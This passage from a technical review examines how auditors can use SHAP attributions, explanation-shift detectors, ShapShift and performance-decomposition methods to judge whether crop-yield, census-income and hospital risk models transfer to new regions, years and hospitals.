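To explain the network's predictions, Mello and colleagues trained it on the first 18 seasons and computed SHAP values for the last two. The average size of the contribution was 760 kg for the crop year, 197 kg for all the weather variables together and 94 kg for the region, so the year accounted for nearly three-quarters of the total.

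This share depends heavily on which seasons they explained. If the network learned a straight upward trend, the year's contribution is the slope times the distance from the average of the 18 training years. The last two seasons are about 10 years from that average, while a typical training season is only 4.5 years from it. In a typical training season, the year would contribute about 340 kg, or just over half the total if the other contributions stayed the same. It would still be the largest contribution, but its share would be much smaller.

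An auditor can also compare the learned trend with the actual one. A contribution of 760 kg over 10 years implies a learned trend of about 76 kg a year. The five-harvest average lags three years behind the harvest it predicts and was too low by 152 kg on average, which suggests that national yields rose by about 51 kg a year. The two figures need not match exactly, because the national one gives more weight to municipalities that harvest more soybeans, but the gap is large enough for an auditor to ask whether the network will predict yields that are too high if growth slows.

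Holding out one season at a time hardly tests this. For most of the held-out seasons, the network had trained on both earlier and later harvests, so it only had to interpolate between years. A real forecast is for a year beyond the training data, so the largest contribution to it is always an extrapolation. The five-harvest average used only past harvests, which makes the network's advantage over it look larger than it would be in practice. Mello and colleagues also chose the network's settings using data from all 20 seasons, including those they later held out. A fairer test would use only the seasons before the predicted one to choose the settings and train the network.

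They acknowledge that the model would need retraining if farming technology began to develop differently. SHAP shows how much of the forecast would be at risk, but as in the irrigation example, the attributions would still look normal after the change had begun.

The region label matters less. Removing it raised the national error from 149 to 162 kg and the average error for a municipality by about 20 kg, with a 95% interval from 3 to 38. Mello and colleagues did not report the same experiment for the crop year. The model could still use location even if the label contributes little, because weather differs between regions and may indicate where a field is.

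They call their approach transferable, by which they mean its design and inputs. Using it in another country would normally require retraining it on local yields. They never held out a region, so their results cannot show how the trained network would perform in a part of Brazil that was not in its training data.

### Sensible rankings as evidence of transfer

Researchers often check whether a model's most important inputs make agronomic sense. In *UniCrop*, Khidirova and Karakuş (2026) present software that collects more than 200 environmental variables for a field and selects a small number of them. On 557 rice yields, their best single model used 15 inputs and reached an R² of 0.66 in cross-validation. They report that SHAP "confirmed agronomically plausible relationships" and describe the software as a foundation for transferable agricultural analytics.

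A model with sensible inputs may still have learned a shortcut and fail elsewhere. The ranking of its inputs is evidence against a shortcut only if a model with one would have been less likely to produce that ranking. Here, every variable on the original list describes weather, vegetation, soil or terrain, and the selection procedure guarantees that at least one variable from each major family reaches the final round. A model that had only learned which districts have high yields could identify them by elevation, soil carbon and temperature, all of which an agronomist would find sensible.

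The score of 0.66 has the same weakness unless the cross-validation kept neighbouring fields in the same fold. An auditor should also check whether the researchers repeated the selection of the 15 inputs within each fold. The selection favours variables associated with yield, so running it once on all 557 fields would let the test yields influence the choice. Holding out whole districts and repeating the selection each time would address both problems.

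The bolus readings in the cattle posture model, discussed earlier, were a sensible input that failed. Adjei's simplest models used greenness, moisture and rainfall, so any ranking of their inputs would have looked plausible, but the models failed in the held-out countries. Even an input that affects yield may affect it differently elsewhere.

An implausible ranking is more informative than a plausible one, which rules out only obvious faults such as the text classifier's reliance on the word "Posting".

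### Attributions that should differ between regions

An auditor who required attributions to stay the same in a new region would reject good models, because crops grow differently in different places. *Explainability of Sub-Field Level Crop Yield Prediction using Remote Sensing* (Najjar, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) covers soybeans in Argentina and Uruguay and wheat and rapeseed in Germany, using detailed yield maps of 1,061 fields. The pattern of importance differed by crop and region, and the growth stages that mattered most agreed closely with the agronomic literature.

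The German sites have a growing season of about 200 days and get 500 to 700 mm of rain a year, while the South American sites have a season of up to 300 days and get 1,000 to 1,900 mm. It would be suspicious if a model gave the same calendar weeks the same importance in all three countries.

However, agronomy may not explain all the differences Najjar and colleagues found. They trained a separate network for each crop and country, so the networks may have learned different rules from different data. Only the two soybean networks allow the same crop to be compared between countries. The most influential growth stages also changed with how often the researchers sampled the satellite images, even though the plants' growth had not changed.

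Their summary of importance also hides some differences that an auditor would want to see. If a is the attribution of colour band b at time t, the importance of time t is

$$TI_t = \frac{\sum_b |a_{b,t}|}{\sum_{b'}\sum_{t'} |a_{b',t'}|}.$$

Taking absolute values removes the sign, so an input that raises the predicted yield in Argentina and lowers it by the same amount in Uruguay looks equally important in both. Dividing by the total also removes the overall size, so doubling every attribution would leave the summary unchanged. These summaries show when and where the model gets its information, but the auditor needs the signed attributions in kilograms to check whether the model uses that information in the same way.

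Tong and Wang's importance maps offer a cleaner comparison because they can explain the same trained network in several regions. For soybeans and rice, the most important weeks shifted with the local growing season, while the most important colour bands stayed largely the same. One would hope to see this pattern in a model that recognises a crop by how it develops. An auditor can check for it by aligning the regions by days since planting instead of by date and seeing whether the important periods coincide.

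Some patterns are real in one region but don't transfer to another. In France, fields that grow maize or soybeans in summer are often already green between January and March, probably because farmers grow another crop such as rapeseed in the off-season. Similar fields in the United States are not green in those months. When Tong and Wang included the early months in the inputs, accuracy fell on other continents but hardly changed between neighbouring European countries. An agronomist shown that a model relied on winter greenness might reasonably accept it as a sign of crop rotation, even though the pattern doesn't hold in the United States.

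## Income models moved between US states and years

Every year, the US Census Bureau asks people in every state much the same questions in its American Community Survey. Weekly hours of work therefore mean the same thing in Kansas as in California, whereas hospitals used different scanners and the Bangladeshi cattle sellers probably changed how they measured height. In 2021 Frances Ding, Moritz Hardt and two colleagues used the survey to create a set of prediction tasks called Folktables. Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPSHIFT*, use five of them: predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, has a job, has public health insurance, lives at the same address as a year ago, and commutes for more than 20 minutes. Each task has data for the 50 states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018, which makes 255 possible settings. Because the survey also records the outcomes,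 researchers can hide them from an audit method and then use them to check its results.

Concept shift can occur even when the forms are identical. The income threshold is $50,000 in every state and year. If all wages rose by 10% between 2014 and 2018, some people would cross the threshold with the same job, education and hours as before. A model trained on 2014 data would then predict too few high incomes for 2018, and none of its inputs would reflect the change.

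### The explanation shift detector

The explanation shift detector is the domain classifier that Mougan and colleagues train on a model's attributions. The following procedure is from the 2025 journal version of their paper.

1. Train the model on records from the training setting, such as California in 2014.
2. Compute Shapley values for the model's predictions on other records from that setting, and label each row of values 0.
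3. Compute Shapley values for the inputs from the new setting, such as Kansas in 2018, and label each row 1.
4. Train a classifier on half of these rows to predict the label, and compute its AUC on the other half.
5. Compare the AUC with 0.5, the score for guessing.
6. If the AUC is clearly higher, read the classifier's weights to see which inputs now contribute differently to the predictions.

The second step uses records kept out of training because a model may have memorised its training records. If those were used, the classifier might detect which people were in the training data instead of the difference between states.

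Suppose an income model scores people by their standardised weekly hours of work and gives commuting time a weight of zero. Commutes in the new state are longer by one standard deviation, and nothing else differs. A domain classifier trained on the inputs can reach an AUC of 0.76. But the attribution of commuting time is zero for everyone in both states, and the attribution of hours has the same distribution in both, so a detector that uses the attributions has an AUC of 0.5. The detector correctly raises no alarm, because the model's scores have the same distribution in both states.

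Mougan and colleagues ran a similar test with XGBoost. They drew 50,000 records with three independent inputs and made the outcome depend on the product of the first two. Adding 1 to the third input changed its distribution but did not detectably change the predictions or Shapley values.

The invented example depends on the weight being exactly zero. With a weight of 0.01, the attribution of commuting time is the input divided by 100. Rescaling a column doesn't make two groups harder to tell apart, so the best possible AUC goes back up to 0.76, although the average score has moved by only a hundredth of a standard deviation. A classifier that penalises large weights may make only partial use of such a small attribution. Because the AUC measures how reliably the attributions differ and not the size of the difference, an auditor should also report the change in each input's average attribution,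 in the units of the prediction.

Attributions can also reveal a change that tests of single inputs miss. If a model multiplies two independent inputs with mean zero, neither input moves the prediction on average until the other is known, and the Shapley formula gives each of them half the product:

$$S_1 = S_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,x_1x_2.$$

If the correlation between the inputs rises from 0 to 0.2 while their variances stay at 1, the average of each attribution rises from 0 to 0.1. Mougan and colleagues simulated this change with XGBoost, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷ for both attributions, although it detected no change in either input alone. But since each attribution is half the prediction, comparing the predictions would also have revealed the change.

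### Comparisons with simpler tests

Mougan and colleagues compared the detector with seven other measures of shift in two experiments. In the simulation, they gradually raised the correlation between two inputs. In the experiment on US income data, they trained a model on white respondents, without race as an input, and then added a growing share of people from another racial group. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the size of the change they introduced.

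| What the measure compares | Simulation | New group, logistic regression | New group, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions, with a classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Inputs, with a classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Predictions, with a classifier | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Inputs, Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Predictions, Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Predictions, Wasserstein distance | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
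| Order of the inputs' importance | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| The model's uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The detector is the only measure that scores at least 0.98 in every column. On the real data, though, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the inputs did equally well, and it needs neither Shapley values nor the model. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is not statistically significant. In the simulation, the Wasserstein distance between predictions came very close. (This is the average distance by which one would have to move the values of one distribution to obtain the other.)

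These correlations are also an odd way to judge an alarm, because a measure scores best if it rises in a straight line as the shift grows. A test that detected a small shift at once and then levelled off would score worse. The classifier on inputs was also at a disadvantage in the simulation if it was linear, as the detector was, because a linear model misses a change in correlation alone.

The poor results for rankings of input importance matter more to auditors, because people often compare these rankings. Mougan and colleagues give a simple case in which every input rises by the same amount, and all the attributions change but their order stays the same. The cattle posture model similarly kept its top-ranked input.

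The detector's AUC also depends on the choice of models. Mougan and colleagues paired seven kinds of model with six on the same shift, using one in each pair as the predictor and the other as the detector, and the AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.63. In another experiment, decision trees only one or two levels deep showed almost no explanation shift. So an auditor can't adopt a universal cut-off, such as 0.6. A better baseline is the AUC that the same detector reaches on two samples from the training setting, where nothing has changed.

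### California in 2014, other states in 2018

Mougan and colleagues tested a real change of setting by training XGBoost to predict income in California in 2014 and applying it to seven places in 2018. The AUC of their detector, a logistic regression, was lowest for California in 2018, where only the year had changed, and highest for Puerto Rico.

To find out which inputs were responsible, they then refitted the detector on 1,000 random samples from each place and measured how far its weights moved from those fitted on samples from California in 2014. The table gives the Wasserstein distance for four of the ten inputs.

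| Input | Puerto Rico | Kansas | Hawaii | Minnesota | Texas | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 0.81 | 1.10 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Race | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Occupation | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Hours worked | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Place of birth stands out, as one would expect, because many people live in the state where they were born. The model learned about people born in Kansas only from those who had moved to California, and they may earn more or less than people with the same education who stayed in Kansas. The attributions cannot show whether this is so, but they give economists a reason to check.

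The pattern also varied by task. Puerto Rico again differed most for employment and for staying at the same address, mainly because of citizenship, while Kansas differed most for commuting time. A detector that responds to how each model uses its inputs should produce different results for different tasks, although the tasks also had different sets of inputs.

The detector would miss a general rise in wages, so the low AUC for California in 2018 offers only limited reassurance. Mougan and colleagues write of pure concept shift that "such changes do not affect the model."

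They do not compare the detector's AUC with the model's loss of accuracy in each state, although Folktables contains the outcomes needed to do so. Puerto Rico could have the most unusual attributions and still have fairly accurate predictions. Plotting the loss of accuracy against the AUC for the 50 states and Puerto Rico would show whether a higher AUC usually means a larger loss. That would be much more useful to an auditor than another comparison of the measures' sensitivity.

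### ShapShift and changes in the average prediction

An auditor may want to know why a model predicts a high income for more people in one state than in another, even if every prediction is correct. ShapShift, a method that Bewley and colleagues at J.P. Morgan published in April 2026, attributes the change in the average prediction to changes in the population.

The method is easiest to follow for a single decision tree. Each person goes through a series of yes-or-no tests and ends at a leaf, which gives a fixed prediction. If the tree stays the same, its average prediction can change only when the shares of people passing the tests change. ShapShift uses the Shapley formula to divide the change in the average prediction among these shares. It replaces the old shares with the new ones in every possible combination and averages the effect of each replacement.

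Suppose (again, the numbers are invented) that a tree gives a 0.1 probability of high income to people who don't work full time, 0.3 to full-time workers without a degree and 0.7 to full-time workers with one. In the old state, half the people work full time, and 40% of those have a degree. In the new state, 70% work full time, but only 20% of those have a degree. The average predictions are:

| | Old share with degrees | New share with degrees |
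|---|---|---|
| Old share in full-time work | 0.280 | 0.240 |
| New share in full-time work | 0.352 | 0.296 |

The contributions are therefore

$$\phi_{\text{full time}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.352-0.280)+(0.296-0.240)\bigr] = +0.064,$$

$$\phi_{\text{degree}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.240-0.280)+(0.296-0.352)\bigr] = -0.048.$$

They add up to the total change of +0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. Someone who monitored only the average would probably have ignored this rise, although the model was now making predictions for a very different workforce.

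Bewley and colleagues measure degree holders as a share of full-time workers, rather than of everybody, because they can change that share without affecting the share of people in full-time work. If they instead changed the share of all people who both work full time and have a degree, they would have to shrink or enlarge some other group to keep the total at 100%, and the result would depend on which group they chose.

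A random forest or XGBoost model combines many trees, so one tree's shares do not fully determine its average prediction. For these models, ShapShift examines the trees separately. It calculates the whole model's average prediction in each leaf of a tree and adds one more player to the formula, which stands for changes in those leaf averages. That player's contribution is the unexplained part of the shift:

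$$\text{percent unexplained} = 100 \times \frac{|\phi_{\text{leaf averages}}|}{|\mu_{\text{new}}-\mu_{\text{old}}|},$$

where μ is the average prediction in each setting. ShapShift then reports the tree with the lowest percentage. For a neural network, which contains no trees, it grows a new one, choosing splits so that the network's average prediction in each leaf is as similar as possible in the two settings. On a diabetes data set, a tree with ten leaves grown in this way left 8.1% of the shift unexplained, compared with 73% for an ordinary tree trained to imitate the network.

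Bewley and colleagues tested ShapShift on 250 shifts in Folktables, using 50 random pairs of state and year for each of the five tasks. They used trees with eight leaves, so each explanation had seven contributions. For every kind of model, the explanations left less than 6% of the shift unexplained on average. To check the contributions, they reweighted the records from one setting so that a single share matched the other setting and measured how the average prediction changed. The median correlation between these changes and the contributions was above 0.998. For neural networks, two rival methods, which pair similar people across the two settings, had median correlations of 0.875 and 0.755 on their own versions of this check and took about ten times as long as ShapShift.

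These are good results for explaining a shift in predictions, but two things limit what an auditor can conclude from them. The unexplained part is a sum over leaves, so a rise in one leaf can cancel a fall in another. ShapShift also picks the best of 100 trees, so it may pick one in which the changes happen to cancel rather than one whose tests explain the shift. Bewley and colleagues found that forests with more trees tended to leave less unexplained, but one would expect that whether the chosen trees explained the shift or their changes just canceled. An auditor could check by looking at the change in each leaf separately.

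The other problem is that every model was trained on data from both settings, so none of the 250 tests measured how a model transfers to a state or year it had not seen. ShapShift would run the same way on a model trained in one state, but its explanations might be less complete.

### Changed predictions and wrong predictions

Both methods describe how a fixed model's predictions change in a new population, and the change may be correct. In one of Bewley and colleagues' examples, a tree with 1,000 leaves predicts whether people have public health insurance. Its average prediction rises from 29% to 35% between two arbitrary mixtures of states. The largest contribution, 4.2 percentage points, comes from a fall from 78% to 29% in the share of disabled people who live in Alaska. Bewley and colleagues infer that the model has picked up a real inequality between states. If so, the higher prediction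 is right. But if the tree had greatly underestimated coverage in Alaska, ShapShift would have given the same explanation.

The same limit applies to another example in ShapShift, where the predicted rate of malignant breast tumours falls by 25 percentage points between cases reported in January 1989 and later ones. ShapShift attributes most of the fall to an increase in cases with a low score for one feature of the cell nuclei, but acknowledges that its method cannot determine whether the cause is biological or a change in testing. The lower rate would be right if the later patients were healthier, but the model may have missed some tumours if laboratories had started scoring the same cells differently.

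An auditor needs outcomes to tell these cases apart, as with the irrigation model in a cool season. With outcomes, the auditor could apply ShapShift to the model's errors instead of its predictions, because the version for neural networks works for the average of any single number calculated from the data. Other researchers have designed methods to divide a loss of accuracy among its causes, and these methods have mostly been tried on hospital models.

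### Why causal inputs might transfer

If no explanation can show that a relation will hold, perhaps an auditor could still require the model to use only inputs that cause the outcome. This would rule out shortcuts such as identifying a wolf by the snow behind it. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested whether using only causal inputs helps models generalize.

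The theoretical argument for causal inputs is strong but depends on demanding assumptions. If a model's inputs include every direct cause of income, and each combination of causes affects income in the same way everywhere, then the relation between inputs and income stays the same however much the inputs change. The only shift is then covariate shift. The predictor that follows this causal relation has the smallest worst-case error of any predictor when the inputs can change without limit.

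That guarantee concerns the worst case. If the inputs change only moderately, a model that also uses the effects of income, or variables merely associated with it, may do better than one that uses only its causes. If an important cause is missing from the data, the relation between the remaining causes and income can differ between states.

### Sixteen tasks with causal and non-causal inputs

Nastl and Hardt used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, including several from the census survey. In each task they trained models on some groups of people and tested them on another. For diabetes, for example, the groups were racial. They consulted published research and a medical practitioner to sort the inputs by their relation to the outcome:

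- An input is causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. For diabetes, these inputs include sex, education and having smoked in the past.
- The arguably causal set adds inputs that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them. Obesity is an example, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also increase weight.
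- An input is anti-causal if the outcome affects it and the reverse is unlikely. High blood pressure is in this group, since diabetes raises the risk of it.

They then trained boosted trees, neural networks and several methods designed for new domains on each set of inputs. They tuned each method over 50 trials and chose the model with the highest accuracy on the training groups, as a developer without outcomes from the new group would have to do.

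In all 16 tasks, the best model with all inputs was more accurate than the best model with only causal inputs, both on the training groups and on the new group. Accuracy with the arguably causal inputs was in between. Adding anti-causal inputs to the causal ones improved accuracy on the new group.

One might expect causal models to start from a lower accuracy but lose less of it. Nastl and Hardt measured this loss as the shift gap,

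$$\Delta = \text{accuracy on the new group} - \text{accuracy on the training groups},$$

and found that it was no smaller for the causal models, allowing for sampling error. Special methods for learning causal relations did not help either. These methods look for patterns that hold across several training groups, and they typically performed about as well as ordinary models trained on the causal or arguably causal inputs.

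Part of the difference surely comes from how few inputs the causal models had. The income task has 23 inputs, of which Nastl and Hardt counted four as causal. In two tasks based on intensive-care records, they counted five out of 7,491. A model with so little information about a patient will probably do badly in any hospital. So the experiment doesn't show that a causal input transfers worse than a non-causal one. It still counts against the advice to use only causal inputs, since anyone who follows that advice will usually have few inputs left.

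Nastl and Hardt conclude in the preprint's abstract that practitioners who want to generalise to new domains "might as well train the best possible model on all available features." This seems too broad, because the Potsdam collar model did better without bolus readings in its second summer, and the networks that had learned the watermark made errors because of it. Nastl and Hardt studied tables of personal information, where few relationships may change so drastically.

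### A reply about place of birth

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that many of the supposedly causal inputs did not have a stable relation to the outcome. They used Nastl and Hardt's plots of concept shift to examine three tasks in which the causal models had fallen furthest behind. In the income task, place of birth and race, two of the four causal inputs, were among those with large shifts, while many non-causal inputs had little or none. A model with all the inputs therefore had more stable information to use.

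Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified these inputs or lacked data on other causes that affect both the inputs and the outcome. The second explanation seems quite plausible for place of birth. Being born in Kansas probably affects a person's income, but the effect depends on things such as local employers and the reasons people move, which the survey does not record.

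The two sides partly agree. Nastl and Hardt say that their results are compatible with causal theory, but that real data of this kind are unlikely to satisfy its assumptions. Machlanski and colleagues also think that the assumptions failed. For an auditor, either view means that an input's relation to the outcome may change in the next state, even when an expert correctly says that the input affects the outcome.

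To show when dropping inputs helps, Machlanski and colleagues generated data from

$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + \text{noise},$$

where x is the causal input, **r** is a set of non-causal inputs and the noise has variance 1. In training, s is 1. When s was also 1 in the test, the model with all inputs did better. When s was −1, so that the relation with **r** had reversed, the model with only x did better.

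We can work out where the advantage changes hands. Assume that all the inputs are independent and have mean zero, and let B be the variance that **r** contributes to the outcome in training. With plenty of training data, the expected squared errors in the new setting are

$$\text{all inputs: } 1+(1-s)^2B, \qquad \text{causal input only: } 1+s^2B.$$

The model with all inputs is better whenever s is above ½, so dropping the inputs involved in a relation helps only if the relation has lost more than half its strength. This may be why using all inputs worked so well in the 16 tasks, where many relations probably weakened by less than half. A watermark that becomes equally common on cats and dogs has an s of 0, well below the threshold.

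However, the simulation does not show that causal inputs are more stable than others. In the equation as written, **r** helps to produce y just as x does, so it is equally causal. They differ only in that the researchers kept the coefficient of x fixed and changed the coefficient of **r**. The simulation therefore compares stable inputs with unstable ones, and an auditor still has to find out which inputs are stable.

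An auditor with outcomes from two past settings can fit the same model in both to estimate directly how much the strength of each relation differs. If the inputs are roughly independent, the threshold of one half applies to each input separately. An auditor of an income model could use Folktables to make this comparison across many states and several years, while a developer with two summers of cattle data can make it only once.

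## Hospital risk models: dividing a loss of accuracy among its causes

A hospital that has used another hospital's risk model for a few months knows some of its own patients' outcomes. If the model has been less accurate than its developers reported, the auditor can use those outcomes to find out why. The remedy depends on the cause. If the new hospital has more patients of a kind for whom the model's predictions were always less accurate, the developers can retrain it on their old records and give those patients more weight. If similar patients have different outcomes at the two hospitals, the new hospital will probably need to collect new records. If the hospitals use diagnosis codes differently, it may be easiest to change how staff enter them.

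### Switching one distribution at a time

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide a change in performance among its causes with the Shapley formula. The players are the distributions that can differ between the hospitals. The value of a set T of distributions is the change in performance when only those distributions switch to the new hospital's version:

$$v(T) = \text{performance}(T \text{ new, the rest old}) - \text{performance}(\text{all old}).$$

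Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 20% of patients at the old hospital are over 70, compared with 60% at the new one. At the old hospital, the model is right about 90% of younger patients and 80% of older ones. At the new hospital, the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, and the model is right about only 82% of younger patients and 62% of older ones. Its overall accuracy is then:

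| | Old relation | New relation |
|---|---|---|
| Old mix of ages | 88% | 78% |
| New mix of ages | 84% | 70% |

Switching the inputs alone costs 4 points, switching the relation alone costs 10, and switching both costs 18. Averaging over the two orders of switching gives the shares:

$$\text{inputs: } \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[4+(18-10)\bigr]=6, \qquad \text{relation: } \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[10+(18-4)\bigr]=12.$$

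The two separate losses add up to only 14 points. The other 4 arise because the new hospital has more older patients, for whom the relation changed most. Neither change alone would have caused this extra loss, so the formula splits it equally between them.

A cause's share can therefore differ from the accuracy the hospital would regain by removing that cause. If the hospital could restore the old relation, accuracy would rise by 14 points, from 70% to 84%, although the relation's share is 12. The irrigation model shows the difference more clearly. Suppose the growers plant the deep-rooted variety in a season when every field is also one unit drier. The drier weather alone would cause no error. The new variety alone adds 0.25 to the mean squared error, and both changes together add 0.5. The formula therefore assigns 0.125, a quarter of the loss, to the weather. A developer who responded by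 collecting more records of the old variety in dry weather would gain nothing, because the model already makes no errors in those conditions.

No real hospital combines the new patients with the old relation, so the 84% has to come from reweighting the old hospital's records. In the example, each older patient gets a weight of 3 (60/20) and each younger patient gets a weight of 0.5 (40/80). With many inputs, Zhang and colleagues calculate the weights from a domain classifier, which estimates the chance that a patient came from the new hospital. If it was trained on equal numbers of patients from both hospitals and estimates a 75% chance, the patient's weight is 0.75/0.25, or 3. To switch the relation, they train a second classifier that also receives the outcome, and divide its odds by those of the first.

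### The causal graph and the overlap

The auditor chooses whether to divide the data into the inputs and their relation to the outcome. In the example of pneumonia in January, a rise in prevalence changes both the distribution of X-rays and the probability of disease given an X-ray. An auditor who used those two as players would divide the loss between them, although the rise in prevalence caused all of it.

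Zhang and colleagues therefore require a causal graph, a diagram showing which variables directly affect which others. Each variable's distribution given its direct causes becomes one player. They give an example in which a model loses the same amount of accuracy whether the input causes the outcome or the outcome causes the input. The right graph generally cannot be identified from data alone, so someone who knows the hospital has to supply it. The method also assumes that the graph includes every relevant variable and that the distributions can change independently.

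Few hospital data sets are likely to meet these conditions. According to *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), the relation can differ between medical centres because standards of care differ or because unrecorded factors, such as genetic alterations, are more common in one place. Without data on either, an auditor can still use the method to attribute a loss of accuracy to the relation, but cannot use it to tell whether to investigate the patients or their treatment.

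Reweighting also requires overlap: every kind of patient at the new hospital must also occur at the old one. If the old hospital never admitted anyone over 90, no weight can make up for the missing records. Even one such patient may not be enough, because the result could then depend on whether the model was right about that person.

Zhang and colleagues checked the method on simulated data in which a model relied heavily on a hidden cue. When they weakened the cue's link to the outcome and also altered an input that the model used less, the method assigned all of the loss to the weakened link. For comparison, they took the SHAP values of the inputs that had shifted and scaled them to add up to the loss. This failed because it can assign losses only to inputs, not to a change in how the outcome arises.

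### Intensive-care patients in the Midwest and the South

In their main hospital study, Zhang and colleagues trained an XGBoost model to predict deaths in intensive care at four hospitals in the Midwestern United States and tested it at four in the South. To imitate an audit with few outcomes, they used only 250 Southern records. In the graph, they grouped the variables into age, other demographics, vital signs, laboratory results, whether surgery was elective, and death.

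They measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so a higher score is worse. The score rose by 0.0366 between the regions. The shift in age accounted for 0.0108 of the increase, or 29.5%.

Much of that shift was artificial. Earlier work had found only small losses of accuracy between these regions, so the researchers made younger patients five times as likely as older ones to enter the Midwestern training sample. The result shows that the method can detect a shift the researchers created, but not how much of a real loss between the regions would come from age.

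They then simulated a remedy by adding records of older Midwestern patients and retraining the model. The Brier score in the South improved by 10.8%, and the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the Southern records alone or on both regions combined, probably because 250 records were too few to train the model well.

An audit with so few records can also get the shares badly wrong. In a separate simulation with 200 records, the estimated share of the relation was typically off by about 0.18, by our calculation from the published errors, when the true share was 0.17. The errors shrank towards zero with more data. The intensive-care study had thousands of Midwestern records, which may have helped, but its 29.5% is best read as a rough figure.

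### Three later methods

The method in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives confidence intervals for the shares and does not need a full causal graph. The auditor only has to separate baseline inputs, such as age and sex, from later ones, such as diagnoses. The method switches the baseline inputs first, then the later inputs, then the relation. Because the relation is always switched last, its share includes any loss that arises only when the relation and the inputs change together. In the invented hospital, the method would attribute 4 points to the inputs and 14 to the relation, instead of 6 and 12. Both divisions are correct by their own rules, so an auditor who compares reports from two hospitals should check that they used the same rule.

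The method then ranks individual inputs by how well a change in each explains where accuracy fell. In one test, Feng and colleagues took a model trained to predict 30-day readmission among general patients at a large American hospital and applied it to patients with heart failure. Accuracy fell from 70% to 53%, mainly because the inputs had shifted. The average of nearly every input differed significantly between the two groups, so a list of shifted inputs would have been useless. The ranking picked out two diagnoses, one for conditions caused by drugs or toxins and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians at the hospital found this plausible because more than 80% of its heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use.

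This test applied the model to a new group of patients rather than a new hospital. In a second test, the accuracy of a model that predicted whether people had public health insurance fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana. The drop came mainly from a change in the relation between the inputs and insurance status, and income was the most important input. Feng and colleagues suggest that the cost of living may explain this, because the same income can mean different things in the two states.

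An average loss may also hide large differences between groups of patients. In the invented hospital, accuracy falls by 18 points among older patients and by 8 among younger ones. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method for finding the groups with the largest losses and the reasons for them. The paper applies the method to heart-failure readmissions at an academic hospital and a safety-net hospital, which serves many poor and uninsured patients.

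If the relation has changed, the auditor will want to know for which inputs. Lyu and colleagues keep the old model fixed and use outcomes from the new hospital to fit a correction:

$$g\bigl(E[y \mid x]\bigr) = h(x) + \sum_j \delta_j x_j.$$

Here h is the old model's output, and g converts the average outcome to the same scale, such as log odds. A lasso penalty sets most of the corrections δ to zero, and a nonzero correction suggests that the input's relation to the outcome has changed. With enough data, the corrections for the irrigation model with the deep-rooted variety would be close to −0.5 for dryness and zero for temperature. On real records, the method detected a weaker association between respiratory failure and COVID-19 hospitalisation after the Omicron variant arrived, which agrees with the medical literature.

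A lasso can also select an input by chance. One version of the method guards against this by adding a "knockoff" of each input, an artificial column with the same correlations to the other inputs but no connection of its own with the outcome. If the correction selects the knockoff about as readily as the real input, the auditor should not trust the selection. The method also depends on the change being confined to a few inputs, so a short list of inputs will probably be misleading if the new hospital treats almost everyone differently.

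In *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) present a method for auditors who have no new outcomes. It matches each new record with its likely counterpart in the old data using optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total change. It then replaces some of the new values with the old ones, records how the model's output changes, and uses the Shapley formula to estimate how much each input's shift should affect performance. In their example, specks on a camera lens change several parts of an image, but only some of those changes worsen the model's performance.

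That would help find a faulty sensor, which retraining would not repair. But Decker and colleagues acknowledge the general limit on estimating performance without outcomes, and in case B of the irrigation example their method would have nothing to detect. They raise a similar objection to monitoring services from Amazon and Google that treat changes in attributions as a possible sign of failure, because it is unclear when such changes reliably indicate a loss of accuracy.

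| Method | Outcomes from the new hospital | Other requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Full causal graph, overlap | A share of the loss for each distribution |
| Feng and colleagues | Yes | Baseline inputs separated from later ones, overlap | Shares for inputs and relation, and a ranking of inputs, with confidence intervals |
| Lyu and colleagues | Yes | A change that involves few inputs | The inputs whose relation to the outcome changed |
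| Decker and colleagues | No | A shift that is visible in the inputs | An estimated effect on performance for each input |

### How often the relation changes

An auditor without outcome data would like to know how often accuracy falls because the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and others, which found that this change, called concept shift, was the main cause of lost performance across a wide range of real examples. This agrees with the earlier argument that tabular data tend to lack variables that affect the outcome. The main cause may be different for images. When Zhang and colleagues moved tumour detectors between five hospitals, they found that changes in the images caused most of the loss. This seems reasonable because pathologists label a slide by looking at it.

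Hospital records probably contain both kinds of change at once. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) states that such joint shifts are "more common than not in healthcare", so losses from a combination of changes, like the extra 4 points in the example, may be common too.

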